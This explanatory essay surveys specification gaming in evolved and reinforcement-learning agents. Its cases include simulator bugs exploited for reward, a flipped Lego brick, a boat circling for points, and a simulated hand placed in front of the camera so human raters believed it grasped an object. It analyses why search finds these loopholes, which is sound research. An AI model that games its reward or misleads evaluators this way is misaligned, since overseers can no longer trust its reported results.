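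The choice of engine also mattered. With no robot present, Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket in 300 positions close to where it had been before the original accident. In PhysX, the can flew out in 91 percent of cases. In MuJoCo, which removes an overlap over several steps, it flew out in 5 percent with the default settings and in 42 percent with a faster correction. Someone trying to forecast an exploit therefore needs to know both which engine is used and its settings.

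This error mostly lowered LingBot-VA's score, and the model was not exploiting it. But 19 of its successful episodes on five container tasks included a violent ejection. Of these, 16 were on the can-and-basket task, where a can sometimes lands back in the basket. A learning algorithm that scored those episodes would have reinforced whatever the robot had done just before the ejection, which is how an exploit could begin.

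### Two robots that slid along the ground

The cause of the sliding robot that Code Bullet trained in 2019 is less clear. The clip that Krakovna and colleagues reproduce shows a standing figure fold its legs into a W shape and slide across the screen on its side. They attribute this to a simulator bug but don't identify the faulty calculation or a fix. Judging only from the movement, the bug is most likely in how the simulator handles contact. Friction should soon stop a body lying on its side unless something keeps pushing it, and the hooked legs hold two body parts against each other, much as Sims's jumpers knocked their corners together.

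Dharna and colleagues describe a humanoid that moved in a similar way, possibly without any fault in the engine. Batra and colleagues had trained it in 2024 with an algorithm that looks for as many different gaits as possible, and sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot spent on the ground. They had assumed that this value could not be zero for both feet, because walking requires foot contact. Simulations of this kind usually end the episode when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, but the team removed that rule to see what would happen. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to drive itself forward with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and hardly touching the ground with its feet.

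Dharna and colleagues group this case with box surfing and describe agents as exploiting bugs in a hand-written engine, but nothing in their description requires a bug. A real person can shuffle along the floor on their hips by pushing against it. The surprise came from removing a rule that had hidden such movements, so a more accurate engine might have produced much the same gait. Box surfing and this hip shuffle look alike on video, so strange movement alone isn't enough to diagnose an engine error. A better test is to rerun the same actions with a shorter time step or a different engine and see whether the advantage remains.

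### A force too large to store

In 1997 Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. Feldt wanted a rapid but smooth stop that put little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. He thought the problem was hard and expected evolution to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

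Feldt could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. A computer stores each number in a fixed amount of space. An unsigned 16-bit whole number, for example, can be anything from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to the largest value gives 0, like a mileage counter that has run out of digits. When the hook caught the cable, the evolved controllers created a force so large that the calculation overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. Zero force meant no stress on anything, so the controllers earned a perfect score, though they would have been disastrous on a real carrier.

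Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but rolling over to zero is how whole-number formats behave. In the usual floating-point standard, a result that is too large becomes infinity. A conversion from one format to the other might explain the discrepancy. They also don't say how Feldt repaired the simulator. One simple fix would be to reject any controller whose force exceeds what the cable could bear, a limit an engineer would probably have taken for granted.

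Search can reach the swimmers' exploit gradually, because a slightly faster twitch brings slightly more energy. With an overflow, larger forces should make the score worse until the number passes its limit, when the score can suddenly become perfect. The worsening scores should steer evolution away from the limit, but an evolutionary algorithm usually starts with random candidates, and some of them may have been extreme enough to pass it immediately. That would fit the speed of Feldt's result. The speed also revealed the exploit, because Feldt had a definite idea of how long success should take.

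### Physical models outside their range

Some simulators are accurate only in ordinary situations, even though their code has no mistakes. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow, ball-shaped molecules called buckyballs. They scored the candidates with a well-tested formula for the forces between atoms. The evolutionary algorithm put all the atoms at the same point, where the formula gave a very low energy. According to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists patched the formula to forbid this, but evolution then got another excellent score by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

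The formula was presumably well regarded because it worked for arrangements of atoms that can exist. Nobody had much reason to check what energy it gave for atoms stacked on one another, and nothing in a search for low energy excluded those arrangements. Each patch ruled out one impossible arrangement, but the search could still reach the others that nobody had tested.

### Errors in a learned simulator

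The same weakness is more serious in a learned simulator, where a neural network replaces the physics engine. The network learns from recordings of a world to predict what happens next, and an agent then trains against its predictions. This can take far less computation than running the original simulation. However, the recordings are the network's only source of information about the world, and as an agent improves, it tends to reach situations they don't cover.

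Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, tried this with a version of the computer game Doom. The agent stands at one end of a room and must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the other end. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved at an average score of 750. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network compressed each picture into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller inside the predicted game.

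"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent trained to dodge monsters' fireballs in a neural network's simulation of the video game Doom. In the first experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some episodes. If a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. No movement by the player can do this in the original game.

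Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the learned game allowed this exploit. First, the network modelled the rules only approximately, and sometimes got even the number of monsters wrong. Second, the controller could read the network's internal state, which is roughly like letting a player see the game console's memory, so it could learn which movements made the network predict a future without fireballs.

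To counter this, they made the predicted game more random. The network predicted a range of possible futures, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controlled how widely the simulator sampled from that range. At a higher temperature, fireballs moved less predictably, so a trick that depended on steering the network precisely became less reliable. The table gives average scores for controllers trained at different temperatures.

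| Temperature τ | Score in the learned game | Score in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived for almost the maximum time in the learned game, but in the original game it did slightly worse than random play, which averaged 210. Part of this gap arose because the monsters in the learned game never fired at that temperature, whatever the controller did, so it could not learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the original game than in the learned game, where it had trained, though its scores varied widely between episodes.

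Dharna and colleagues retell the story of the vanishing fireballs but leave out this repair, which makes the case look worse for learned simulators than it was. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that a learning algorithm "will inevitably discover" the tiniest inaccuracies in a learned simulator and exploit them. Ha and Schmidhuber's results don't support such a strong claim, because a simulator that could not keep track of the number of monsters still produced a controller that solved the original task. The 2026 paper's remedy is more persuasive. It trains the simulator through a contest in which one player looks for the policy whose value in the simulator differs most from its value in the real world, and the other corrects the simulator. An ordinary accuracy test checks whether each predicted step is plausible,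 which can miss a small error that a policy can exploit repeatedly.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports a failure of this kind. Its pilot study rebuilt a published learned simulator of the walking robot ANYmal D. The rebuilt versions accurately predicted recordings, including recordings not used in training, but policies trained in them fell over in all 80 episodes when tested in physics. In the simulators built from a single network, the same policies had fallen at most about once in 500 episodes.

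The 10,000 rows of recorded data included no falls, so the simulators had no examples of one. Even when given the true history of a robot about to topple, these single-network simulators predicted the fall in at most 12 percent of cases. The failed policies' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original paper's policy.

The study calls this "model exploitation in a concrete form", and the distance from the data supports that description. But the policy may have failed partly because it was never penalized for falling, which would leave it no incentive to learn balance even if it didn't exploit the simulator's errors. Either way, someone who noticed that the robot never fell in the recordings could have predicted trouble with balance before training began. The high accuracy on held-out recordings would have suggested no such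 trouble, because those recordings also showed only successful walking.

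## Which unexpected solutions need no error in the physics?

The first creatures Karl Sims evolved on land needed no error in the physics, unlike his twitching swimmers. He scored each creature on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, he hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving.

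The taller a body is, the further it moves when it topples. If a thin, even pole of height H falls flat without slipping, its centre moves H/2 sideways. Over ten seconds that averages H/20 per second, so a pole 10 metres tall scores half a metre per second without moving a joint. If it then flips end over end once, its centre travels another H and the score triples. A real pole would do the same. The energy comes from the creature's upright starting position, and evolution could increase it by making the body taller.

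The short test also favoured falling. If it had lasted 100 seconds, a single fall would have earned a tenth of the score, while a steady walker would have scored the same. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature use up the energy of its starting position before he rewarded motion.

### Two ways to score a jump

Peter Krcah of Charles University in Prague built on Sims's work with different software, and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. His first fitness function was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test:

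F₁ = max over t of z_c(t)

where z_c(t) is the height of the centre of gravity at time t. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved.

The tower scores well because F₁ includes the height at which the centre of gravity starts. If a 15 cm creature's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, a 7 cm jump gives it a score of 7.5 + 7 = 14.5 cm. A tower taller than 29 cm whose centre of gravity is also halfway up scores higher without jumping.

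For the next experiments, Krcah followed the block that was closest to the ground at the start. If b is that block, the new fitness function was

F₂ = max over t of z_b(t)

A motionless tower now scored about zero, because its lowest block never left the ground. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall and still scored nearly ten times as high as before. The scores surprised Krcah, who found the explanation by watching the creatures move. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung up into the air.

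When the head is on the ground and the pole points upwards, the foot is about a pole's length above the ground, and that length is roughly the score. A weak kick is enough, because the heavy head's fall supplies most of the energy that lifts the light foot.

A jump takes the whole body off the ground, so a more accurate formula would track whichever part of the body is lowest at each moment. Krcah's formula, F₂, tracks the block that was lowest at the start. The two approaches give similar results for a creature that stays upright, which is probably how he pictured a jumper. If the creature turns over, F₂ rewards a long body much as F₁ did.

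### The wrong point on a Lego brick

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment behind the flipped Lego brick. The simulated arm had six joints and a three-fingered gripper. In each episode, it had 7.5 seconds to pick up one brick and stack it on another.

At first the agent received a reward only for a finished stack, and it learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. The team therefore added smaller rewards for progress. In the published version, the agent receives the following at each step, with smoothly varying amounts in between:

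- 0.125 when its fingers are around the first brick
- 0.25 when the first brick is at least 3 cm above the table
- 1 when the bricks are stacked

Popov and colleagues write that meeting the 3 cm condition "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". Designers seldom state such an assumption so plainly. Whether it is true depends on which part of the brick the software measures. While the team was still designing the rewards, one agent flipped the brick, which they attributed to a grasping reward calculated from the wrong reference point.

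Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the brick's bottom face. Suppose the grasping reward begins when this face is higher than h, and the brick has height H. With the brick upright on the table, the face is at height 0 and the agent gets no grasping reward. With the brick upside down, the face is at height H. If H is greater than h, the agent then gets the grasping reward at every remaining step without holding anything. A point in the middle of the brick would have stayed at about H/2 either way, so flipping the brick would have gained nothing.

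The rewards for progress caused two more failures. Some agents gripped the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking. Others held the brick but never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward started. At the published rates, an agent would earn more by briefly giving up 0.25 per step to get 1 per step afterwards, but an agent that has never completed a stack has only experienced losing the grasping reward.

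None of the three failures required an error in MuJoCo, the physics simulator. With the final design, the trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

### A boat race without a finish

The racing game CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progress towards the finish. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company's researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark of how well agents raced.

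The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored about 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

If each target is worth p points and a lap takes T seconds, circling the three targets earns 3p/T points per second for as long as the episode lasts. A boat that follows the course passes each target only once and stops earning points when the course ends. If the points had measured the boat's position along the course, each full circle would have earned nothing, because the boat would have lost on the way back whatever it had gained on the way out.

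Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have learned to circle if the course had lacked a lagoon or the targets had stood elsewhere. The designers therefore could not have found the problem from the scoring rule alone. They also had to know that targets reappeared and that three of them stood close together in open water. Each fact is harmless by itself, as were the rules that combined to make box surfing possible.

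A researcher who saw only the benchmark result would have concluded that the agent raced better than people. The score counted the points correctly, but it was a mistake to treat points as a measure of racing.

### A hand in front of the camera

One way to avoid mistakes in a hand-written reward formula is to have software learn the reward from human choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues developed with DeepMind. A person watches two short video clips of an agent and chooses the one that comes closer to the goal. The software fits a reward function to these choices, and the agent trains on that function while the person continues to compare clips.

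The method works well for goals that are easy to recognise but hard to express as a formula. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgements, which took the evaluator less than an hour. A reward function that OpenAI staff spent two hours writing themselves produced a less elegant backflip.

In another task, a simulated hand had to grasp an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators saw a flat picture from one viewpoint, which made it hard to tell whether the hand was around the object or in front of it. They approved clips with the hand in that position, so the reward function fitted to their judgments gave the position a high value. Training then made the position more common, without the agent needing any idea of what the evaluators believed.

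The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. Everyone involved knew what grasping meant and would have rejected the trick if they had seen it from the side. Their definition, unlike Krcah's, was correct, but they could not see whether the agent had met it.

### Walking without feet

In other cases the agent did what the researchers had asked, and they were surprised that it was possible. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to help a six-legged robot recover quickly from damage such as a broken leg. Before any damage occurred, the researchers used a simulator to build a large collection of different gaits. The damaged robot could then try promising gaits until one worked.

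Six numbers described each gait, one for each leg, giving the share of time that the leg's foot spent on the ground. Each number could be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites searched for the fastest gait for each combination and found gaits for about 13,000 of them.

One combination required the robot to walk with all six feet never touching the ground. Lehman and colleagues, who include Antoine Cully and several members of his team, report that the researchers thought this was impossible. When the algorithm returned a gait anyway, they watched the video and saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

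Two details of the measurement made this possible. The simulator recorded only contact by the feet, so the robot could push against the ground with other parts of its legs without being counted. It also ignored the first few tenths of a second, to measure the settled gait rather than the starting position, so the robot could begin on its feet and turn over before the count began.

The researchers had assumed that "no feet on the ground" meant "no legs on the ground". The team whose simulated humanoid shuffled along on its hips later made nearly the same assumption about foot contact and was also surprised. So a published surprise does not always help the next group foresee a similar one, even when both groups use the same measurement.

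### Arms with a part disabled

MAP-Elites also produced an unexpected result in work by Ecarlat and colleagues, again reported by Lehman and colleagues. A simulated robot arm had to move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, it could grasp the box and even throw it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily.

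The algorithm found movements that used the box to open the gripper. The arm pushed the box towards its own base, moved the gripper closer, and swept it quickly across the table. Hitting the box forced the fingers apart, and they closed on it. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of places.

The fingers had no power, but they could evidently still move when something pushed them hard enough. Many real mechanisms behave like this, although a real gripper might lock or break. The researchers had removed one way of opening the fingers and assumed this would keep them shut.

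In work published in 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to make a simulated OSCAR-6 robot arm reach a point in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. They watched the arm and found that they had unknowingly introduced a bug that disabled its main motor, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets.

The arm still reached the targets. It turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, which rotated the whole robot slightly, and it repeated this until it arrived. The difference in speed was probably essential. If only the elbow moved and the base turned without friction, the effects of the two movements on the base would cancel exactly. With friction, the base can stay still during the slow movement and slip during the fast one. People can move across the floor on an office chair in a similar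 way, by jerking their bodies without touching the ground.

The simulator did have an error, but it made the task harder, and the arm used inertia to overcome it. In a simulator exploit, by contrast, the agent benefits from the error. A forecaster who had known about the dead motor would probably have predicted failure for distant targets, and would have been wrong about both the score and the strategy.

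### Experts and Move 37

AlphaGo's move 37 belongs with these cases because it was legal and broke only a convention. Dharna and colleagues collected accounts from Marc Lanctot and David Silver of DeepMind. Lanctot watched from the London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the technology behind AlphaGo, was explaining the match. The move made Baker stop talking. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan might be and how the game would go.

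These people had helped build the program, but knowing how it worked did not let them foresee the move or evaluate it quickly. One look at the video showed that the boat was not racing, whereas even well-informed spectators had to wait for the rest of the game to judge Move 37.

Silver, who was with the team in Seoul, says Move 37 is now part of Go knowledge. Unlike an unwelcome trick such as flipping a Lego brick, which teaches people about their reward function, the move taught them about the game itself. Silver also describes how a later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, during 40 days of training. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. Lanctot points to a 2023 study which found that human play had improved as a result of such moves found by AI.

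### Telling welcome surprises from unwelcome ones

Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped brick and Move 37 at opposite ends of a spectrum, with the task specification becoming more correct toward Move 37. In their view, the same ability to find novel solutions produces both. A researcher testing a learning algorithm would see the flipped brick as a good sign, because the agent found a new way to score, while someone who wants the bricks stacked would see it as a failure. Krakovna and colleagues therefore claim that nothing objective separates the two kinds of solution.

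This is right if the only evidence is what happened in training. In both cases the agent scored well and surprised specialists. Someone who had the reward function and a recording, but didn't know what the designers wanted, could not tell which surprise was welcome. Judging by how strange the behavior looked would not help, since walking on elbows looks odder than turning over a brick.

But the designers usually have a specific intention, and in many of these cases an ordinary sentence stating it is enough to decide whether a result matches it. A brick lying upside down on the table is not on top of the other brick. A boat that circles in a lagoon has not finished the race, and a pole that turns over has not jumped in the sense Krcah meant. The designers would almost certainly agree with these judgments, even though Krcah's second attempt at a formula was no better than his first. Although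 the choice of intention is not objective, whether a result matches a stated intention can be quite objective.

AlphaGo played Move 37 in a game it won. The rules of Go define winning completely, and winning was what AlphaGo's makers wanted. If they had wanted a program that played like a human teacher, the same move might have counted against it.

A stated intention is less helpful when the work has more than one purpose. The arm with the disabled gripper moved the box to many places, as the algorithm was asked to do. Lehman and colleagues say it also undermined the intent of the experimenters, who had disabled the gripper to prevent grasping. Someone studying how robots cope with damage would welcome the same result. The hiders who guarded food by trapping the seekers are a similar case, because they met the goal without using the defence the researchers might have wanted to study.

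In other cases, the designers may not yet have decided what they want on the point in question. Walking on elbows satisfied the request for a gait without foot contact, and it suited a project that needed as many different gaits as possible. But the real robot used a depth camera to estimate its speed, and a gait that turned the robot over might have made the camera useless. The OSCAR-6 arm likewise reached its targets, but repeated jerks could wear out a real machine, just as the fusion controller's use of the wrong coils strained the tokamak. In such cases, the designers have to see the solution before they can decide whether it is acceptable.

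Lehman and colleagues' classification of these cases is not entirely consistent. They list elbow walking among legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, but put the forced gripper and the OSCAR-6 arm under "unintended debugging", alongside creatures that drew energy from faulty collisions. That label describes what the researchers learned from OSCAR-6, since the arm's odd movement led them to the dead motor, but neither that movement nor elbow walking needed a bug to work.

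## Why does trial-and-error search find what people overlook?

Specialists failed to foresee elbow walking and the circling boat, and many of them had written the reward function or the simulator. The searches that found these solutions began with random actions or random candidates. Part of the explanation is that people make few attempts and bring assumptions about objects and what a game is for. A search makes millions of attempts and keeps whatever scores best, even when the score is wrong. It also tends to find solutions that are easy to reach, which may not include the textbook one. The search doesn't need to be more intelligent than the designer to do this, though greater intelligence could add to the surprise.

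### What people assume about a game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much players rely on their assumptions. They built a browser game in which the player steers a figure to a key and then to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. They then made versions with different appearances or controls but the same underlying structure and shortest route. A separate group of 120 people played each version. The researchers asked players to finish quickly but did not tell them the goal. The table gives averages.

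| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Dangerous things look attractive and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
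| As for empty space above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Dummy blocks hide which blocks are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual clues are missing | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door both looked like plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. But knowing what a key is for mattered less than assuming that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. These more general assumptions are so basic that a player would hardly think to mention them. Without any of the visual clues, so many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

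The researchers also trained a learning agent on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for the algorithms of the time. The agent received extra reward for exploring. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the difference between platforms and empty space did not significantly affect its performance. But when similar things no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many steps. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which processes every part of the picture in the same way. The agent's design therefore also contained an assumption. The results average only successful runs, so they leave out any effect on how often the agent failed.

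Human assumptions usually help a great deal. In another small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 after the researchers changed its appearance, while the agent needed about 4 million actions for either version. A designer who thinks like a player will therefore be right about most games, and will have little practice at noticing when an assumption fails.

In another game, people's assumptions led them to miss rewards. The game contained a robot, a princess and some rewards hidden in empty space. The 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward on average because it wandered into places that people saw no reason to visit. The researchers built this game to penalize a sensible assumption, so we can infer little from it about how often such assumptions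 fail.

Game developers can use an agent's lack of assumptions to find bugs. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) at the games company Electronic Arts built a test level in which one wall lacked a collision mesh, the invisible surface that makes a wall solid. A scripted character followed a map of the intended routes and never went through the wall. A learning agent, rewarded for approaching its goals, learned to walk through it. The team had planted the fault, so the test doesn't show that human testers would have missed it. Bergdahl and colleagues credit human testers with covering a level well because they play in many different styles.

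### Limits that nobody wrote down

Designers' assumptions also affect what they include in a specification. Lehman and colleagues, some of whom did the work, describe an evolutionary algorithm that designed a system of lenses. Its solution was twice as good as two families of designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal, but it contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. The specification did not rule this out, presumably because no optical designer would have considered such a lens.

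Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues had a similar experience in geophysics when they used an evolutionary algorithm to work out the structure of the ground from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each candidate structure with a standard criterion from the field. The best candidates scored very well, but an expert saw chaotic piles of many-sided rocks and said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them.

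In both cases, someone already had the missing knowledge. A lens maker could have given a maximum thickness, but the designer had to think to ask for one. It is hard to list every way a lens design could be absurd, and an expert who never considers absurd designs has little reason to try.

### How many attempts a search makes

Suppose that random play produces some trick once in 10 million episodes, so its probability in one episode is p = 0.0000001. In N independent episodes, the expected number of occurrences is pN, and the chance of seeing the trick at least once is

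1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The hide-and-seek agents played about 380 million episodes before box surfing appeared. In that many episodes, a trick with a one-in-10-million chance of occurring in each would be expected 38 times and would almost certainly appear at least once. A tester who plays 1,000 games has a 0.01 percent chance of seeing it. A team would need about 6,900 such testers to have an even chance.

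A few computers can make this many attempts. Bergdahl and colleagues ran their game on four machines, with a fifth for training, and estimated that the agents acted as fast as 3,000 human players. The agents repeated every action three times, so counting each decision only once lowers the estimate to 1,000 players.

Training can make a trick much more or much less likely than independent random sampling would. Consider a trick with five steps, each of which random play gets right once in a hundred tries. Random play would complete the sequence once in 10 billion episodes, so 380 million random episodes would probably not produce it. But if each step earns some extra reward, the agent can learn one before it needs the next. Finding all five then takes about 500 tries, plus the practice needed to make each step reliable. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver describes AlphaGo's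 self-play in these terms, saying that the algorithm stacks "micro discoveries" on top of each other millions of times.

Training can also stop an agent from trying new things, because a policy that already earns a high reward mostly repeats itself. The agents at Electronic Arts spread out evenly over the level early in training, but by the end they kept close to the best route. If a trick lies far from that route, its expected number of occurrences could be well below 38.

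Making many attempts helps little if nothing earns reward along the way, as with stacking Lego bricks. In experiments by Dubey and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm called A3C did not come close to solving even the small game in 10 million steps. A calculation that treats attempts as independent therefore underestimates an agent's chance of finding tricks it can reach through a series of rewarded steps, and overestimates its chance of finding tricks that are isolated or far from what it already does. Box surfing was probably reachable through rewarded steps, since the seekers had already learned to move objects and climb ramps.

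The figure for the human tester is just as rough, because people don't play at random. A tester who suspects a particular fault may find it in one game, while one who thinks it impossible may never look for it. Lehman and colleagues give an example from the Atari game Q\*bert, which people had played for decades. An evolutionary algorithm from the University of Freiburg found a way to complete the first level that kept the game from moving on to the next. The platforms blinked and the agent collected points almost without end, raising the best published score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

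Q\*bert's original developers had not known about this bug, though they had worked on a different version of the game. People had presumably played Q\*bert many times, so the number of attempts can't fully explain why they missed it. Human players tend to try similar, sensible things, so a million of their games may test less of the software than a few thousand odd ones.

### How selection favours errors

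A search chooses candidates by their measured scores, which may be wrong. Write a candidate's score as

measured score = true value + error

Even if measurement errors average zero, the candidate with the best measured score tends to have a large positive error. When many candidates are of similar quality, which one scores highest depends on these errors.

For normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, probability theory gives a simple bound. The expected largest of N errors is at most

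σ√(2 ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. To derive it, let A be the expected largest error and λ any positive number. Because the exponential function curves upwards, exp(λA) is at most the expected value of exp(λ × largest error). That in turn is at most the sum of the same quantity over all N errors, which for normal errors is N·exp(λ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

A ≤ (ln N)/λ + λσ²/2

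The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln N)/σ, which gives the bound. The bound holds even if the errors are not independent, which is useful because the candidates in a search are often near copies of each other. The table compares the bound with the expected value for independent errors.

| Candidates N | Bound | Expected largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1σ | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 3.0σ | 2.5σ |
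| 1,000 | 3.7σ | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3σ | 4.9σ |

If every robot in a population truly walks 10 metres, and measurements have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ = 1 metre, the best of ten robots will appear to walk about 11.5 metres and the best of a million about 14.9, all of the apparent improvement being error. When true ability also varies, selection does find better robots, but it overstates how good they are. If ability is normally distributed with standard deviation τ, then on average a fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's lead over the mean is error. That fraction is half when σ equals τ, and a tenth when σ is a third of τ.

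The bound grows slowly, so a wide search does limited damage when errors are small and normally distributed. But a physics engine's errors are often nearly zero in most situations and enormous in a few. Suppose gaits that don't exploit an error cover at most 20 metres, but one candidate in a million triggers a collision error that throws it 100 metres. A person who checks 100 candidates has a 0.01 percent chance of seeing such a candidate. A search through 10 million should find about ten and rank them above all the others. Evolution can then enlarge the error as well as select for it.

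An evolved lens design scored better than an expert's, but would probably have performed worse once manufactured. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005) compared an evolved imaging lens with one that an expert had designed in about 40 hours. On paper, the evolved lens was better, focusing light into a spot about half the size. The researchers then simulated 20 copies of each design with small manufacturing faults, such as a lens slightly too thick or off centre. They estimated that 90 percent of lenses built to the expert's design would have a spot smaller than 32 micrometres, compared with 63 micrometres for the evolved design.

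The evolved lens had lost its advantage because it was up to four times more sensitive to manufacturing faults. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only twenty copies. The score left out manufacturing entirely, so its error was systematic, unlike the random errors in the formula. The expert had used experience to avoid shapes that were sensitive to such faults, and Thibault and colleagues remark that this kind of judgement is hard to put into numbers.

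The same researchers had better results on a contest problem that optical designers tackled at a 1990 conference. *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007) reports that people at the time believed the best entries could not be improved. One evolved design beat them, and another seemed to rediscover an expert's solution. Gagné and colleagues, who wrote their paper to enter a competition, call the improvement significant, whereas Thibault and colleagues call it slight. Thibault's group also found that the experts' design focused light more evenly when measured across the whole field of view instead of at three chosen points.

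### Solutions that are easier to reach

Trial-and-error search settles on some unintended solutions because it is more likely to come across them than the alternatives. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) studied eight small robots in a pen with a lamp in the middle. The robots were real, so simulator errors could not explain the results. Each robot had two light sensors and two motors, and had to reach the lamp as often as possible. The more often a robot succeeded, the more often it broadcast its control settings. Nearby robots could adopt those settings, sometimes with small changes.

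In the textbook solution, from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, the robot turns towards whichever side is brighter, so it weaves its way to the lamp. The team tuned such a controller by hand for comparison. In many runs, however, the evolved robots moved in loops, always turning in the same direction but varying the size of the curve with the light. A few approached the lamp in reverse.

The evolved robots reached the lamp slightly more often than the hand-tuned ones, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Watson and colleagues suggest that the evolved robots' looping worked better with slow light sensors. A weaving robot that drove too fast could pass the lamp before it detected the change in direction, so the team had to run it below full speed.

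Lehman and colleagues, who include Watson, state that spinning filled an extremely large part of the search space and the textbook solution a relatively tiny part. The 2002 paper is more cautious and lists this as one possible reason for the loops. The controller is simple enough to check part of the claim by counting. Let s be 1 if the left sensor is brighter and 0 otherwise. The two motor speeds are

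left = a·s + b and right = c·s + d

where each of the four weights is a whole number from −8 to 7. That makes 16⁴ = 65,536 possible controllers. The robot turns left when the right motor is faster, and right when the left motor is faster.

Of these controllers, 45,800 (70 percent) turn the same way whichever sensor is brighter, and only 6,580 (10 percent) turn towards the brighter side. Many in the first group would circle uselessly, but most in the second group lack the forward motion and gentle, balanced turns that the textbook solution also needs. The count doesn't give success rates, but it supports the claim that a search would produce spinning robots far more often than the textbook solution. Someone who expected the textbook solution because it was the best known would have had no reason to count them.

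A loophole can also be much simpler than the intended solution. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best agents had almost no connections in their neural networks and ignored most of what they sensed. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so an agent could succeed by eating every second object. To do this, it only had to remember the last reward, instead of remembering each kind of object as the researchers intended. The strategy stopped working once the researchers randomised the order.

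### Creativity or the designer's ignorance?

Lehman and colleagues call results like these creative under a standard definition, which requires something to be both original and effective. They acknowledge that evolution lacks a human inventor's foresight and intention. Dharna and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can produce new knowledge because it rewards strategies that work, even if no person has used them before. Silver considers Move 37 a clear example of creativity.

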